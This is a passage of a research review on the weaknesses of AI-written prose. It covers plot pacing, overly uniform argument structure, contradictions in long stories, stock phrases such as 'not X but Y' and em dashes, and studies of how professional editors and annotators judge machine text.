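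Film plots give clearer evidence about weight. Tian, Huang and colleagues compared human and machine plots in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024). They collected 819 synopses of recent films from Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write a synopsis for each from the same genre and opening situation. Sixteen annotators with training in English or story analysis then marked five turning points in 440 of the synopses: the opportunity, the change of plans, the point of no return, the major setback and the climax. Three annotators read each synopsis.

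The first three came at about the same place in both sets, but in GPT-4's plots the setback and the climax came too early and got little space. This seems to matter to readers, since one annotator complained that characters make a plan and everything goes according to it. Over half of GPT-4's plots followed a single pattern, in which the hero gets into trouble and then out of it. Plots of steady decline made up 14.6% of the human synopses and 1.3% of GPT-4's. A synopsis of about 700 words leaves little room for pacing, and GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer models show related habits in much longer stories.

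*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) used a model to work out a premise for each of 10,272 published short stories. Five models then wrote stories from the same premises: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash answered 304 questions about each one, such as how often it jumps in time or whether the narrator comments on the theme.

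Narrators explained the theme in 77% of the machine stories and 52% of the human ones. Typically, a story about grief ends with the narrator stating what the character has learned, much as a weak paragraph ends by restating its point. The machine stories also had simpler plots, with no subplot in 79% of them, compared with 57% of the human stories.

A classifier given only such narrative choices, and nothing about wording, separated human from machine stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100. Russell and colleagues then had Gemini rewrite the clichés and purple passages in 278 of its own stories. The classifier's score on these stories fell only from 95.5 to 93.9, so improving the sentences had left the organisation largely unchanged.

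The human stories in this comparison had all been published, and most had presumably been edited, whereas the models worked from only a premise. The labels also simplify the stories. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026), an audit of the StoryScope questions, notes that the questions about perspective do not fully capture who tells a story and whose point of view shapes it.

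Stream-of-consciousness writing, in which people put down thoughts as they come, could test whether models can write without a tidy plan. In *Unstructured Minds, Predictable Machines*, Dzhubaeva, Trinley and Pissani (2025) gave two small models the first half of such essays by students and asked them to write 24 more sentences. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it trained to reason using DeepSeek-R1's answers. The subtitle describes the paper as a study of narrative cohesion, but the researchers did not count pronouns, connectives or any other links between sentences.

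The study provides very little evidence about cohesion because it instead measured how predictable the text was and how closely the continuations resembled the students' own second halves in meaning and shared phrases. The resemblance was low, but it would probably also be low between two people's continuations of the same diary. One model's text was more predictable than the students' (a perplexity of 1.9 against 2.7), and the other's was less predictable (3.9).

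### Whether models organise too much

People who defend machine prose against the criticism that it is disorganized sometimes say it is too orderly. A chatbot's essay has an introduction, supporting points and a conclusion, in the expected order. Two studies from 2026 support this reply.

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared opinion essays by people with essays by recent GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax models. The human essays came from *New York Times* debates (median length 352 words) and *Boston Review* forums (median 1,150 words). A model labelled the role of each paragraph, such as thesis, support, concession or proposal, and the researchers counted which roles followed which.

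| After a paragraph of support, the next paragraph was | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| More support (*New York Times*) | 50.5% | 36.0% |
| More support (*Boston Review*) | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| A proposal (*New York Times*) | 12.3% | 29.4% |
| A proposal (*Boston Review*) | 7.2% | 17.7% |

The models tended to state a thesis, support it briefly and then propose what should be done. People were more likely to stay with the evidence and mixed in more explanation. When Kim and colleagues told the models to vary the flow of their arguments as widely as possible, the pattern changed only slightly. But the study measured variety rather than quality, and a reader in a hurry may prefer an essay that gets to its proposal sooner.

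The other study, *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), looked at introductions to research papers. Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas used a standard scheme with three "moves", which divide into ten smaller steps. The writer first establishes a territory (why the subject matters and what others have found), then establishes a niche (what is missing), and finally occupies the niche with the new study.

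The researchers gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B the content of 76 published applied linguistics articles, the details of the works each introduction cited and a target length. Each model wrote every introduction twice, once from a plain request and once with the scheme in the prompt. ChatGPT labelled the steps in all the introductions, at 92% of the accuracy of trained human annotators.

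Human authors used 5.3 of the ten steps on average, and 28% left out a whole move. The models used between 6.1 and 7.4 steps and almost always included all three moves. When a human author had left out the niche, the statement of a gap, or the claim that the subject was important, the models added it at least 86% of the time. Some human introductions opened with the new study, but none of the 608 machine introductions did.

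A student who had learned the scheme and read a summary of the models' habits correctly distinguished Claude's introductions from human ones in 108 of 120 cases. The student cited the structure of the argument as the reason far more often than the style.

Sadallah and colleagues did not measure which introductions were better, and a journal's referee might well want the missing gap statement. But their results help to explain how the same prose can seem both shapeless and overorganised. A conventional plan sets out which parts to include and in what order. The writer still has to decide whether a part is obvious to these readers and can go, or needs three paragraphs. A model can follow the plan without making those decisions, so every expected part is present and none stands out. The boiler paragraph has this problem on a small scale, with a proper opening, middle and conclusion but no emphasis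 on any of them.

*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) reports some evidence of the same evenness in argumentative essays. Rhetorical devices were spread more uniformly through machine essays than through human ones, as if they were used whether or not the argument called for them. Tidy, resolving conclusions were common in both. They appeared in 76% of machine essays and in 67% and 69% of two groups of human essays, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

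There is little evidence on non-fiction, and most of it comes from short opinion essays and from introductions in a single academic field, where conventions differ even between specialisms. The large studies of long texts have used fiction, so the complaint that later sections of long machine-written reports don't build on earlier ones is based mostly on readers' experience.

### Contradictions in long texts

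Contradiction is easier to measure than weight, because a checker can quote two passages that can't both be true. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 prompts to get stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words from a wide range of models. Another model, o4-mini, picked out passages that might conflict, compared them in pairs and recorded its evidence. In one example, a patient is called Michael Johnson in a hospital file and Robert Wilson on his identity card.

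| System | Contradictions found per 10,000 words | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.11 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 5,584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 |
| LongWriter-Zero, trained for long texts | 0.67 | 13,393 |
| SuperWriter, a multi-step writing system | 0.67 | 6,036 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 |
| DOME, an outlining system with a memory | 1.03 | 8,399 |
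| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.45 | 1,442 |

These rates are low. For the best model, the checker found about one contradiction in every ten stories. The true rates are probably higher, because the checker found only 550 of the 1,000 errors that Li and colleagues planted in 200 stories. Two professional web novelists who read the same stories found only 171, so readers probably miss many contradictions in long machine texts too.

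The facts that models later contradicted usually appeared in the first third of the story, and the contradictions clustered around the middle. Geographical errors came, on average, almost a third of the story's length after the original fact, while errors of perspective came after about a twentieth. An editor who checks one paragraph at a time would therefore catch few of the geographical errors.

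At these lengths, the evidence doesn't show that consistency collapses, although longer stories do contain more contradictions. The number rose roughly in proportion to length, so the rate per page stayed about the same. *ConWriter* (2026), which describes a system for writing long stories, reports that some models made fewer errors per word in stories four times as long. It adds that a long story can have a lower error rate because a few errors are spread over more words, provided the rest is consistent.

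The 19 types of error that Li and colleagues looked for do not include repetition, so a story that told the same scene three times could get a perfect score if the details matched. The checker also cannot distinguish mistakes from deliberate contradictions, such as those of a narrator who turns out to have lied.

### Outlines and training for long texts

A common remedy is to have the model write an outline first and then expand it. The model sets the order of the whole text before it writes any sentences, and it can refer to the plan as it writes. Robbins recommends this for non-fiction, with a sentence in the plan stating what each paragraph does for the argument, and a revision afterwards.

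How much an outline helps depends on what is in it. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 write stories from three kinds of outline. One was plain, another marked three turning points (the point of no return, the major setback and the climax), and the third used a setback and climax written by people. Annotators who ranked the three stories put the one from the plain outline last for suspense 82% of the time and last overall 61% of the time. It made no significant difference whether a person or GPT-4 had invented the turning points. Those written by people sometimes clashed with the rest of GPT-4's plot and made it illogical.

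All three versions used an outline, so the experiment doesn't show whether a plain outline is better than none. It does suggest that GPT-4 could pace a story better when its plan marked which parts to emphasize. But when Tian and colleagues asked for a particular shape of plot, GPT-4 produced it only 54% of the time, and it did worst on stories of decline and stories that needed several reversals.

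Planning can also make the rigidity worse. In their second prompt, Sadallah and colleagues used a kind of outline-first method. They told the models to plan their sequence of moves before writing and said that the moves could come in any order and could recur. All four models still became more uniform. Claude's 76 introductions followed 24 different sequences of moves without the scheme and 11 with it, while the human authors used 36. The researchers suspect that the models copied the order in which the prompt listed the moves. A few of the human authors study this scheme, and the four whose introductions an expert examined followed no common structure.

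Outlines do not prevent contradictions either. DOME, which keeps revising a layered outline and consults a memory of the story so far, had about nine times as many contradictions per word as GPT-5 writing by itself. The systems ran on different models, so this is not a fair test of outlining, but it shows that a good plan can't make up for a weaker model. *ConWriter* keeps a record of the story's facts, checks new text against them and repairs any conflicts, without retraining the model. This addresses consistency, but not whether the events are in a good order or worth telling.

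Reinforcement learning instead changes the model itself. A program can't check an essay the way it can check a sum, so in *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) used a model judge, a language model instructed to pick the better of two texts. They started with small models of 7 to 14 billion parameters that had already learned to imitate good examples. For each writing task, they collected answers from four stronger models and ranked the answers. They kept the tasks on which the small model had the most room to improve.

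During training, the judge compared the small model's new answer with one of the collected answers, beginning with the weakest. A win earned a reward of 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. Once the model had beaten an answer, it faced a slightly better one. In a separate test without this gradual increase, the model faced the best answers from the start. It won too rarely to learn much and ended up with a lower score than before training.

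With the gradual method, average scores on three sets of writing tasks rose from 82.2 to 84.5 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 84.0 to 87.3 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Doubling the number of examples to imitate had not improved the Qwen model's scores. Other judge models gave these scores, but human annotators who compared answers to 100 tasks also tended to prefer the models trained with the gradual method.

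Lei and colleagues scored general quality and did not report structure separately, so a gain of two or three points could come from better order, richer detail or smoother sentences. The reward has the same limitation because it is a single score for the whole text. When a text loses a comparison, the reward does not show whether the cause was a pointless third paragraph or a dull opening. The model can learn the difference only from many comparisons.

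## Stock phrases, vagueness and sameness

Readers who dislike a piece of machine prose often can't name the cause, and many just call it slop. The word covers at least three different things. Suppose a leaflet about the library contains this sentence:

> Sunday opening is not just a change of hours — it is a promise of access, community and opportunity.

The phrase "a promise of access, community and opportunity" is bad in itself because it doesn't tell readers what they could do at the library on a Sunday. The construction "not just X, it is Y" does little harm once, but readers will tire of it if it appears in every paragraph. The long dash in the middle, or em dash, does no harm, though many readers would take it as a sign that a machine wrote the leaflet.

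An editor should replace an empty phrase with information, but a repeated construction only needs to appear less often. Dashes can stay unless the writer worries that readers will suspect a chatbot wrote the text.

Repetition can also occur across many texts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) defines clichés as phrases that have lost their impact through overuse. Someone who reads one story may not mind a "voice barely above a whisper", but an editor who has seen it in forty submissions will. A model that writes for millions of people can turn a phrase into a cliché even if it uses the phrase only once in each text.

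### Counting overuse

To show that a model overuses a phrase, researchers need to compare how many times the phrase appears per 1,000 words in machine text and in human text.

In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, Massaro (2026) compared a 2022 "memoir" by ChatGPT with the opening of *The Education of Henry Adams*, an American autobiography. The phrase "as an AI" occurs 110 times in the memoir's 31,147 words, which is about 3.5 times per 1,000 words, or roughly once a page. In an excerpt of similar length from Adams, the most common three-word phrase, "he could not", occurs 0.7 times per 1,000 words.

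Adams had no reason to write "as an AI", so it is fairer to compare a phrase that both people and models use. Massaro also used two mixed collections of eight million words each, one machine-written and the other human-written. "One of the most" occurred 2,787 times in the machine collection and 870 times in the human one, or 0.35 and 0.11 times per thousand words.

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, automated such comparisons. They had each model write 2,000 pieces from creative writing prompts, then divided the frequency of every word and short phrase by its frequency in human text. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do. The sequence "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as common. (The program had removed words such as "against" and "her" before it counted.)

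Ratios like these are so large partly because people almost never use the phrase. If people use a phrase once in ten million words and a model uses it once in ten thousand, the ratio is 1,000, but the phrase would appear only about ten times in a 100,000-word novel by the model. "One of the most", with a ratio of about three, would appear 35 times. A high ratio is good evidence that a model wrote the text, but how often the phrase appears is a better guide to how much it will tire the reader.

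Massaro also measured variety by dividing the number of different four-word sequences in a text by the total number of such sequences. A text that never repeated a four-word sequence would score 1. Adams scored 0.99 and the ChatGPT memoir 0.76. In the larger collections, human writing scored 0.89 and model writing 0.69. Massaro concludes from this that a human writer is likely to express more ideas than a model in the same number of words.

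The conclusion depends on a coarse assumption, which Massaro acknowledges, that different word sequences have different meanings. "The council refused" and "the council said no" would count as two ideas. Good technical writers also repeat terms on purpose, so low variety is a reason to look more closely at a text but doesn't prove that it contains few ideas.

### "Not X but Y"

This construction is much older than language models. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) identifies it as a form of epanorthosis, a figure of speech in which speakers correct what they have just said. Cicero used it against the conspirator Catiline: "Yet this man lives. Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." The correction adds a fact worse than the first.

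"Not X but Y" is also useful when a reader probably believes X. If a heating engineer tells a village hall committee that the fault is not in the boiler but in the pipes, the committee may save £14,000. But in Boggia's example, "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation," the writer denies something true and replaces it with something grander and less clear.

Boggia had Claude models of three sizes write several kinds of short text, then used a program to count phrases such as "not X, but Y" and "not only X but Y". The prompts never mentioned this figure of speech.

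| Kind of writing | People, per 1,000 words | Claude models, per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 1.49 | 3.35 |
| Argumentative essays | 1.72 | 2.20 |
| Academic abstracts | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Fiction | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Informal questions and answers | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Journalism | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 0.12 | 0.14 |

In speeches, the models used the construction more than twice as often as people did, but in informal answers they used it much less often. Only these two differences were statistically significant by the usual test, and neither would remain so after correcting for the seven comparisons made. The human speakers included Lincoln and Jefferson, whose speeches are an odd standard for judging a 2026 chatbot.

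The program also makes mistakes. When a similar program was checked on Italian text, 82% of the passages it flagged in machine writing were real corrections, compared with only 17% in human writing. The rest were mostly ordinary contrasts. If the English program errs at the same rates, the gap in informal answers almost disappears and the gap in speeches grows to about tenfold.

Other counts differ because they define the figure differently. Paech and colleagues found that some models use "It's not X, it's Y" up to 6.3 times as often as humans do. *Saying More Than They Know* instead counted explicit self-corrections, such as "or rather", in argumentative essays and found fewer in machine essays (0.17 per essay) than in essays by human experts (0.40). Models may often use the figure for emphasis but rarely to revise a claim.

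### Lists of three

Machine essays in the same study averaged 7.13 lists of three, against 3.73 in essays by experts and 4.87 in essays by other people. The machine essays had slightly more sentences, but the difference remains when the lists are counted per hundred sentences, at about 6.8, 4.0 and 5.0. The machine essays came from GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A program labelled the lists, and the study did not check its reliability against human coders.

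A list of three is appropriate when the writer has three things to report. If the playgroup, the choir and the chess club all lost sessions because of the cold, the committee should hear about all of them. The list is a fault when the writer has one thing to say and pads it. *Saying More Than They Know* quotes a machine-written policy report in which algorithms raise "profound, multi-dimensional, and deeply interconnected questions about equity". Readers would lose nothing if the three adjectives were cut, and might then notice that the sentence doesn't say which questions the algorithms raise.

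### The em dash

The em dash is the clearest example of a feature that can suggest machine authorship without being a fault. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, counted em dashes in essays that twelve models wrote on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1 and GPT-5.4 used 1.4, while two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so at least one person used em dashes more often than any of the models.

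Freeburg regards the rate of dashes as a signature of how each developer post-trained its model. Some models' rates are easy to change. When the prompt asked for plain paragraphs without headings, bullets or bold type, but didn't mention dashes, the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 0.2. GPT-4.1's rate was still 9.1.

Em dashes are good evidence of chatbot use across a large number of texts. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, checked the discussion sections of almost 70,000 medical papers on medRxiv, a site where researchers post work before journals review it. The share with at least one em dash rose from 4.2% before ChatGPT's release to 11.6% afterwards, and reached 20.3% in 2025. As Czuma points out, these figures can't show who wrote any one paper. Some people have always liked em dashes, and anyone can delete them from a chatbot's draft.

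Signs of machine authorship also go out of date. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) collected the clues that skilled human detectors relied on. The detectors named "not only but also" and constant lists of three, but they also thought machine text tended to avoid dashes.

People in different settings can name opposite signs of AI writing. For *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues surveyed 74 students in Vermont and collected 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had used to mark pages as AI-generated. Students tended to suspect neutral writing with no opinions, while the editors suspected writing that was promotional or too enthusiastic. Morgenstern and colleagues suggest that both groups were reacting to a tone that didn't suit the setting, since friends expect opinions from each other and an encyclopedia is supposed to be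 neutral.

The researchers did not check whether a machine had written the texts, and three editors placed most of the tags. But their explanation suggests that "This sounds like AI" may be a fair criticism of a text's tone even when a person wrote it.

### What annotators agree on

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what "slop" meant to them, and sorted the answers into seven categories. Professional copy-editors then marked faulty passages in news articles and in short answers to search queries. People had written some of the news articles, and 2024 models such as GPT-4o had written the rest.

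The last column of the table shows how much the copy-editors agreed on whether a text had each fault, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Category | The fault | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Too little content for the length | 0.55 |
| Relevance | Material that doesn't help with the task | 0.24 |
| Factuality | False or invented claims | 0.75 |
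| Bias | Slanted language, or no point of view where one is needed | 0.73 |
| Structure | Repetition and reused sentence patterns | 0.15 |
| Coherence | Poorly organised sentences or text | 0.51 |
| Tone | Wording that is unnatural, wordy or unsuited to the context | 0.24 |

"Structure" here means repetition, and "coherence" covers the order of points. Low density is the opposite of the overpacked sentences people complained about in 2026.

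The three copy-editors who did most of the annotation often marked the same passages, with 64% to 80% of one's passages overlapping with another's. But their agreement on whether a whole text was slop was close to chance, at −0.12 to 0.11. It was still only 0.07 to 0.21 on a measure that accounts for how rarely they used the label. They gave this verdict before marking any passages, so it was partly a first impression.

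Texts with more marked passages were more likely to get the label (correlation 0.63). The copy-editors evidently found the same bad sentences but differed over how many a text needed to get the label. Irrelevance, thin content and the wrong tone were among the best predictors of the label in news articles, while factual errors and repetition were among the best in short answers.

Shaib and colleagues gave the same guide to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini. The models labelled between 3% and 8% of the texts as slop, while people labelled about a third. The models' labels matched the human labels no better than chance.

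### Vagueness

Shaib and colleagues first treated vagueness as a separate category and later merged it into density. This is reasonable because a vague sentence usually tells the reader very little, but a sentence can be vague without being wordy. "Various factors affected attendance" has only four words, and cutting it wouldn't make it more specific.

Vagueness is a fault of content, so a writer can't fix it by choosing better words. To improve "Library attendance fell because of various factors," somebody has to find out that it fell because the Saturday bus stopped running. A useful test is to ask what fact would make the sentence false. "Various factors" would be false if the bus were the only cause, but hardly any library could show that, while it's easy to check a claim like "The Saturday bus stopped in March."

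Writers can also be vague about how sure they are. *Saying More Than They Know* separated expressions of doubt that refer to evidence from those that only sound doubtful, such as general remarks about how complex an issue is. Machine essays had twice as many of the second kind as human essays. They also left the question open at the end 24% of the time, compared with 3% for experts and 8% for other people. The prompt had told the models to take a clear position but also to engage honestly with uncertainty, and the second instruction may have encouraged this.

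People who let a model write for them may express less definite opinions. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 people each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, 45 without access to a model and 55 with the option of using GPT-4o mini. About half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and the others had it write much of the essay. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people without a model. The heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

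Participants were randomly assigned access to the model, but they chose how much to use it. People with no strong view about money may have been the most willing to let a model write, and their essays might have been neutral anyway. A neutral essay can also make a definite claim, such as "Money makes people happier until they can pay their bills, and then it stops helping." GPT-4o labelled the essays as for, against or neutral, and those labels don't distinguish a careful qualification from a refusal to commit.

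### Edits that change the meaning

A more cautious writer might finish the essay alone and ask a model only to correct it. The same researchers tested this use of models on 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. They gave GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku the drafts and an expert's comments, with instructions that ranged from a general revision to grammar corrections only.

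Even the grammar edits could change the argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for the cars. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which supports the opposite conclusion, but still concluded that America was not ready. It also removed "perhaps" and added that America should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

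In another case, GPT-5 mini made a general revision of a paragraph that listed four objections to the cars, including the learning curve and the loss of income in other industries. The model replaced the objections with an admission that "the technology is imperfect". The revision reads more smoothly than the student's version, but a reader can no longer tell what the objections were.

The researchers also used a program that represents each essay as a point, with essays of similar meaning close together. When students revised their own essays, the points moved short distances in different directions. Edits by all three models moved the points further, and mostly in the same direction. This shows how models can make a set of essays more alike even if each edit looks harmless. A teacher who reads the whole set might notice this, but a student who sees only one edited essay can't. The program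 responds to wording as well as meaning, so the movement alone doesn't prove that the arguments changed.

### Why removing the marks need not help

Suppose somebody edits the leaflet to remove every sign of a machine:

> Sunday opening is a promise of access and community.

The dash, the contrast and the list of three are gone, but the reader still doesn't know what the library is offering. A better sentence would state a fact, such as "People who work all week could find a free desk on a Sunday."

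Paech and colleagues built a tool that removes stock phrases on a large scale as a model writes. When the model completes a banned phrase, the tool returns to the start of the phrase, lowers the probability of its first word and has the model choose again. The ban can be partial, so that a word remains available when nothing else fits. In an essay on tapestry weaving, for example, a model might give "tapestry" a probability of 99% after "The art of", and "mural" 0.05%. A hundredfold cut leaves "tapestry" at about 1%, still far above "mural", so the model uses it.

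The tool slows writing by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list of banned phrases, so Paech and colleagues also trained models to avoid the phrases without it. They collected the points where the tool had backtracked and trained the model to prefer other words there, while keeping the rest of its probabilities nearly the same. In Gemma 3 12B, this removed between 83% and 92% of the banned phrases. A more common training method removed about 81% and damaged the writing.

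GPT-5 gave the original model's writing 67.8 out of 100 and the retrained versions between 67.3 and 68.9. Paech and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted to remove the stock phrases without harming the writing. But removing most of the phrases hardly improved the score either. Human readers might have noticed more improvement, since GPT-5 recognised slop poorly in Shaib and colleagues' study.

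One of the paper's examples suggests why the score barely moved. When the model is about to name a princess Elara, the training steers it towards Madelyne, Nadia, Freya or Isolde. Fewer stories then share the same name, but their plots can stay exactly the same.

Removing a construction completely can also do harm. Boggia trained a small add-on for Qwen2.5 7B, an open model, that cut "not X but Y" corrections in Italian texts from 7.5 per 1,000 words to 0.2, below the human rate of 1.2 to 1.4. Without the construction, a writer will find it harder to correct a reader's mistaken belief, so Boggia argues that models should match the human rate for each kind of writing.

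With the add-on set to three-quarters strength, the construction appeared in argumentative texts at the human rate. A one-line instruction to Claude models had a similar effect, cutting the construction by about 70% in speeches and arguments. Boggia measured only how often the construction appeared, not whether the remaining uses were worthwhile, so a model could match the human rate and still put its corrections in the wrong places.

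## How human readers judge machine prose

A program can count how often a model corrects itself, but a person has to read the text to judge whether a correction was worth making. Researchers have put such questions to readers ranging from professional novelists to strangers on the internet. The answers depend on who is reading and what the researchers ask them to do.

### Four ways to ask

A reader can judge a chatbot's report with a rubric, a written list of criteria, by counting how many the report meets. For a report on a village hall's boiler, the criteria might include "recommends a course of action" and "gives the price of a new boiler". The marks show where the report falls short, and two readers can compare theirs line by line. But a report can meet every criterion and still be a chore to read. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation to AI developers, gives the example of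 an eight-line poem about the moon. A checklist can confirm that it is a poem, has eight lines and is about the moon, so a dull poem would get full marks.

In a pairwise comparison, the reader sees two reports, usually without knowing who wrote them, and picks the better one instead of scoring each against set criteria. Most people find this easier than deciding whether a report deserves a 6 or a 7, and the choice can reflect qualities that nobody thought to put in a rubric. However, the method yields little information for the effort. The reader has to read two whole reports to make one choice, gives no reasons for it, and has to choose even if both reports are bad.

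Readers can also mark the faulty passages, as the copy-editors in the slop study did. This works well for faults in one place, such as a cliché or a false claim. But a reader can't underline a missing recommendation, and when a minor point takes up half a page, each sentence may be fine on its own.

The most laborious method is to have the reader edit the text. The changes record what the editor disliked and would have written instead. Developers can also use the original and edited versions as a pair in preference training, since the edited one is presumably better. However, editing takes time and skill, and the result partly reflects one editor's taste.

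### The editing study

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, had professional writers edit 1,057 machine-written paragraphs. They argue that edits make better training data than ordinary choices between two separate answers, which can differ in many ways and be equally flawed.

The questions came from passages in published short stories, travel and food articles, personal essays and an advice column. GPT-4o turned each passage into a question, such as how changes to a father's dating profile had affected his success. Three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, then each answered about a third of the questions with a paragraph. Their instructions were to match the publication's style and to avoid clichés and ornamental language. The answers averaged 205 words, and about three-quarters were fiction.

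In a first round, eight writers edited 200 paragraphs and described each fault in their own words. They used 50 labels, many of which had similar meanings. For example, one writer used "show don't tell" for the fault another called "unnecessary because implied". The researchers merged the labels into seven categories. In the main round, 18 writers with training in creative writing edited all 1,057 paragraphs and chose a category for every change. They made 8,035 edits, about 7.6 per paragraph.

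| Fault | Share of edits | Example of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% | A sky that "seemed to hover" now "hovered" |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% | One long sentence about a drunken friend becomes several short ones |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | 18% | A road is no longer "a concrete behemoth" and simply casts a long shadow |
| Cliché | 17% | The writer cuts a realization that settles over a woman "like a heavy blanket" |
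| Purple prose | Part of the remaining 17% | "A residue of weary resilience" gives way to "She cried without relief" |
| Lack of specificity and detail | Part of the remaining 17% | A woman kept awake by noise reflects that somebody else must be awake too |
| Tense inconsistency | Part of the remaining 17% | Snowflakes that "began to drift" now "drifted" |

The shares were similar for all three models. Awkward wording and poor sentence structure account for almost half of the edits, so professionals were already devoting much of their time to these problems in 2024, well before the complaints about "Claudish". The categories are not very precise. "Began to drift" and "drifted" are both in the past tense, so the last example is really a matter of wording.

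Most edits (74%) replaced one phrase with another of similar length, while 18% mainly cut text and only 8% mainly added it. In a story about a father and daughter at a Japanese restaurant, one writer replaced the hum of conversation and the clinking chopsticks with an explanation that the two had been having this dinner for two years, since the mother's death. An editor of the boiler report couldn't invent a missing fact this way and would have to find it out.

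When models edited the paragraphs, they did worst at adding detail. One model, asked to improve a vague description of a man who embodied a city's frustrations, gave him a face like "a topographic map of the city's corruption and neglect".

The writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10. One writer's median score for the unedited paragraphs was 7 and another's was 2, so the researchers rescaled the scores to remove such differences. The three models' rescaled scores were nearly equal, averaging 4.5 for fiction and between 5.0 and 5.2 for non-fiction. These scores don't show how the models' prose compares with published prose, since the writers did not score the passages that the questions came from.

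To check whether the edits were improvements, 12 of the writers later ranked three versions of 200 paragraphs: the original, a writer's edit, and an edit by the model that had written the paragraph. They did not know which version was which, and nobody ranked a paragraph they had seen before. Three writers ranked each set, for a total of 600 rankings. The writer's edit came first in 65% of them, and the original came last in 60%. The model's edit fell in between, with an average rank of 1.99.

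In half of the sets, the model found the faulty passages itself, and in the other half a writer marked them first. The model's average rank was 1.99 in both cases. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the models were limited more by how well they could rewrite faulty passages than by how well they could find them.

The judges clearly preferred the edited text, but they had all spent hours correcting these same seven faults and may have become especially sensitive to them. The study also can't show whether the paragraphs of a long document build on one another, because it used single paragraphs. Editing long documents this way would be expensive. The editors earned $100 for a batch of 25 paragraphs, which took about three hours. At that rate, a forty-paragraph report would take one editor nearly five hours. The editors also found the work tedious, and the repetitive prose made them feel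 robotic.

### Agreement between raters

Suppose two editors each read 100 pairs of boiler reports and pick the better report in each pair. They make the same choice in 70 pairs. This sounds impressive, but two editors who tossed coins would agree on about 50. The real editors agreed on 20 more pairs than that, out of a possible 50 more, so their agreement corrected for chance is 20 ÷ 50, or 0.4. In general:

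corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0.4 could mean that both editors saw the same clear winner in 40 of 100 pairs and guessed on the other 60. They would then agree on all of the 40 and about half of the 60, or about 70 pairs in total.

Chance agreement is much higher when one answer is rare. If two editors each randomly label one text in ten as slop, they will agree on about 82 texts in 100, mostly because neither labelled them. Two real editors who use the label that often and agree on 85 in 100 would have a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.17.

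Studies measure agreement between judges in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare. In the editing study, Chakrabarty and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 0.505 for the rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, and call this moderate agreement. But three judges ranking at random would score about 0.33 on average, and a score of 0.505 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.26 between two judges' rankings. The overall preference for edited text was still strong because individual differences tend to cancel out over 600 rankings. A panel can therefore be a good guide to which kind of text people prefer even if it is a poor guide to the quality of any one paragraph.

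Low agreement among raters has at least three possible causes. Quality may be subjective, so careful editors may want different things. The raters may lack skill or attention. Or the question may be vague. For example, "Which report is better?" could mean better for a committee member with two minutes to read it, or for an engineer who has to install the boiler it describes.

Researchers could separate these causes of disagreement by showing the editors the same pairs again a month later. Editors with settled but different tastes would repeat their own choices and still disagree with each other, while careless editors would contradict their earlier choices. If the question is vague, the editors should agree more often once the researchers tell them who the report is for.

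The evidence suggests that vague questions cause much of the disagreement. Three writers in the editing study worked on the same 50 paragraphs. The passages they marked overlapped by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the overlap fell to 0.23 when only passages given the same category counted. For example, two of them objected to numbers that glared at the narrator "like an unsolvable riddle". One called it a cliché and the other called it unnecessary exposition, and both were right. The copy-editors in the slop study likewise agreed more about which passages were faulty than about whether a whole text was slop.

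Some of the disagreement is probably due to taste. One of the three writers made 9.4 edits per paragraph, while the others made about six. Lack of skill or attention must also contribute, at least in long texts, since the two professional novelists who checked stories for planted contradictions missed most of them. Readers who each notice a different small share of the mistakes will disagree even if they have the same standards.

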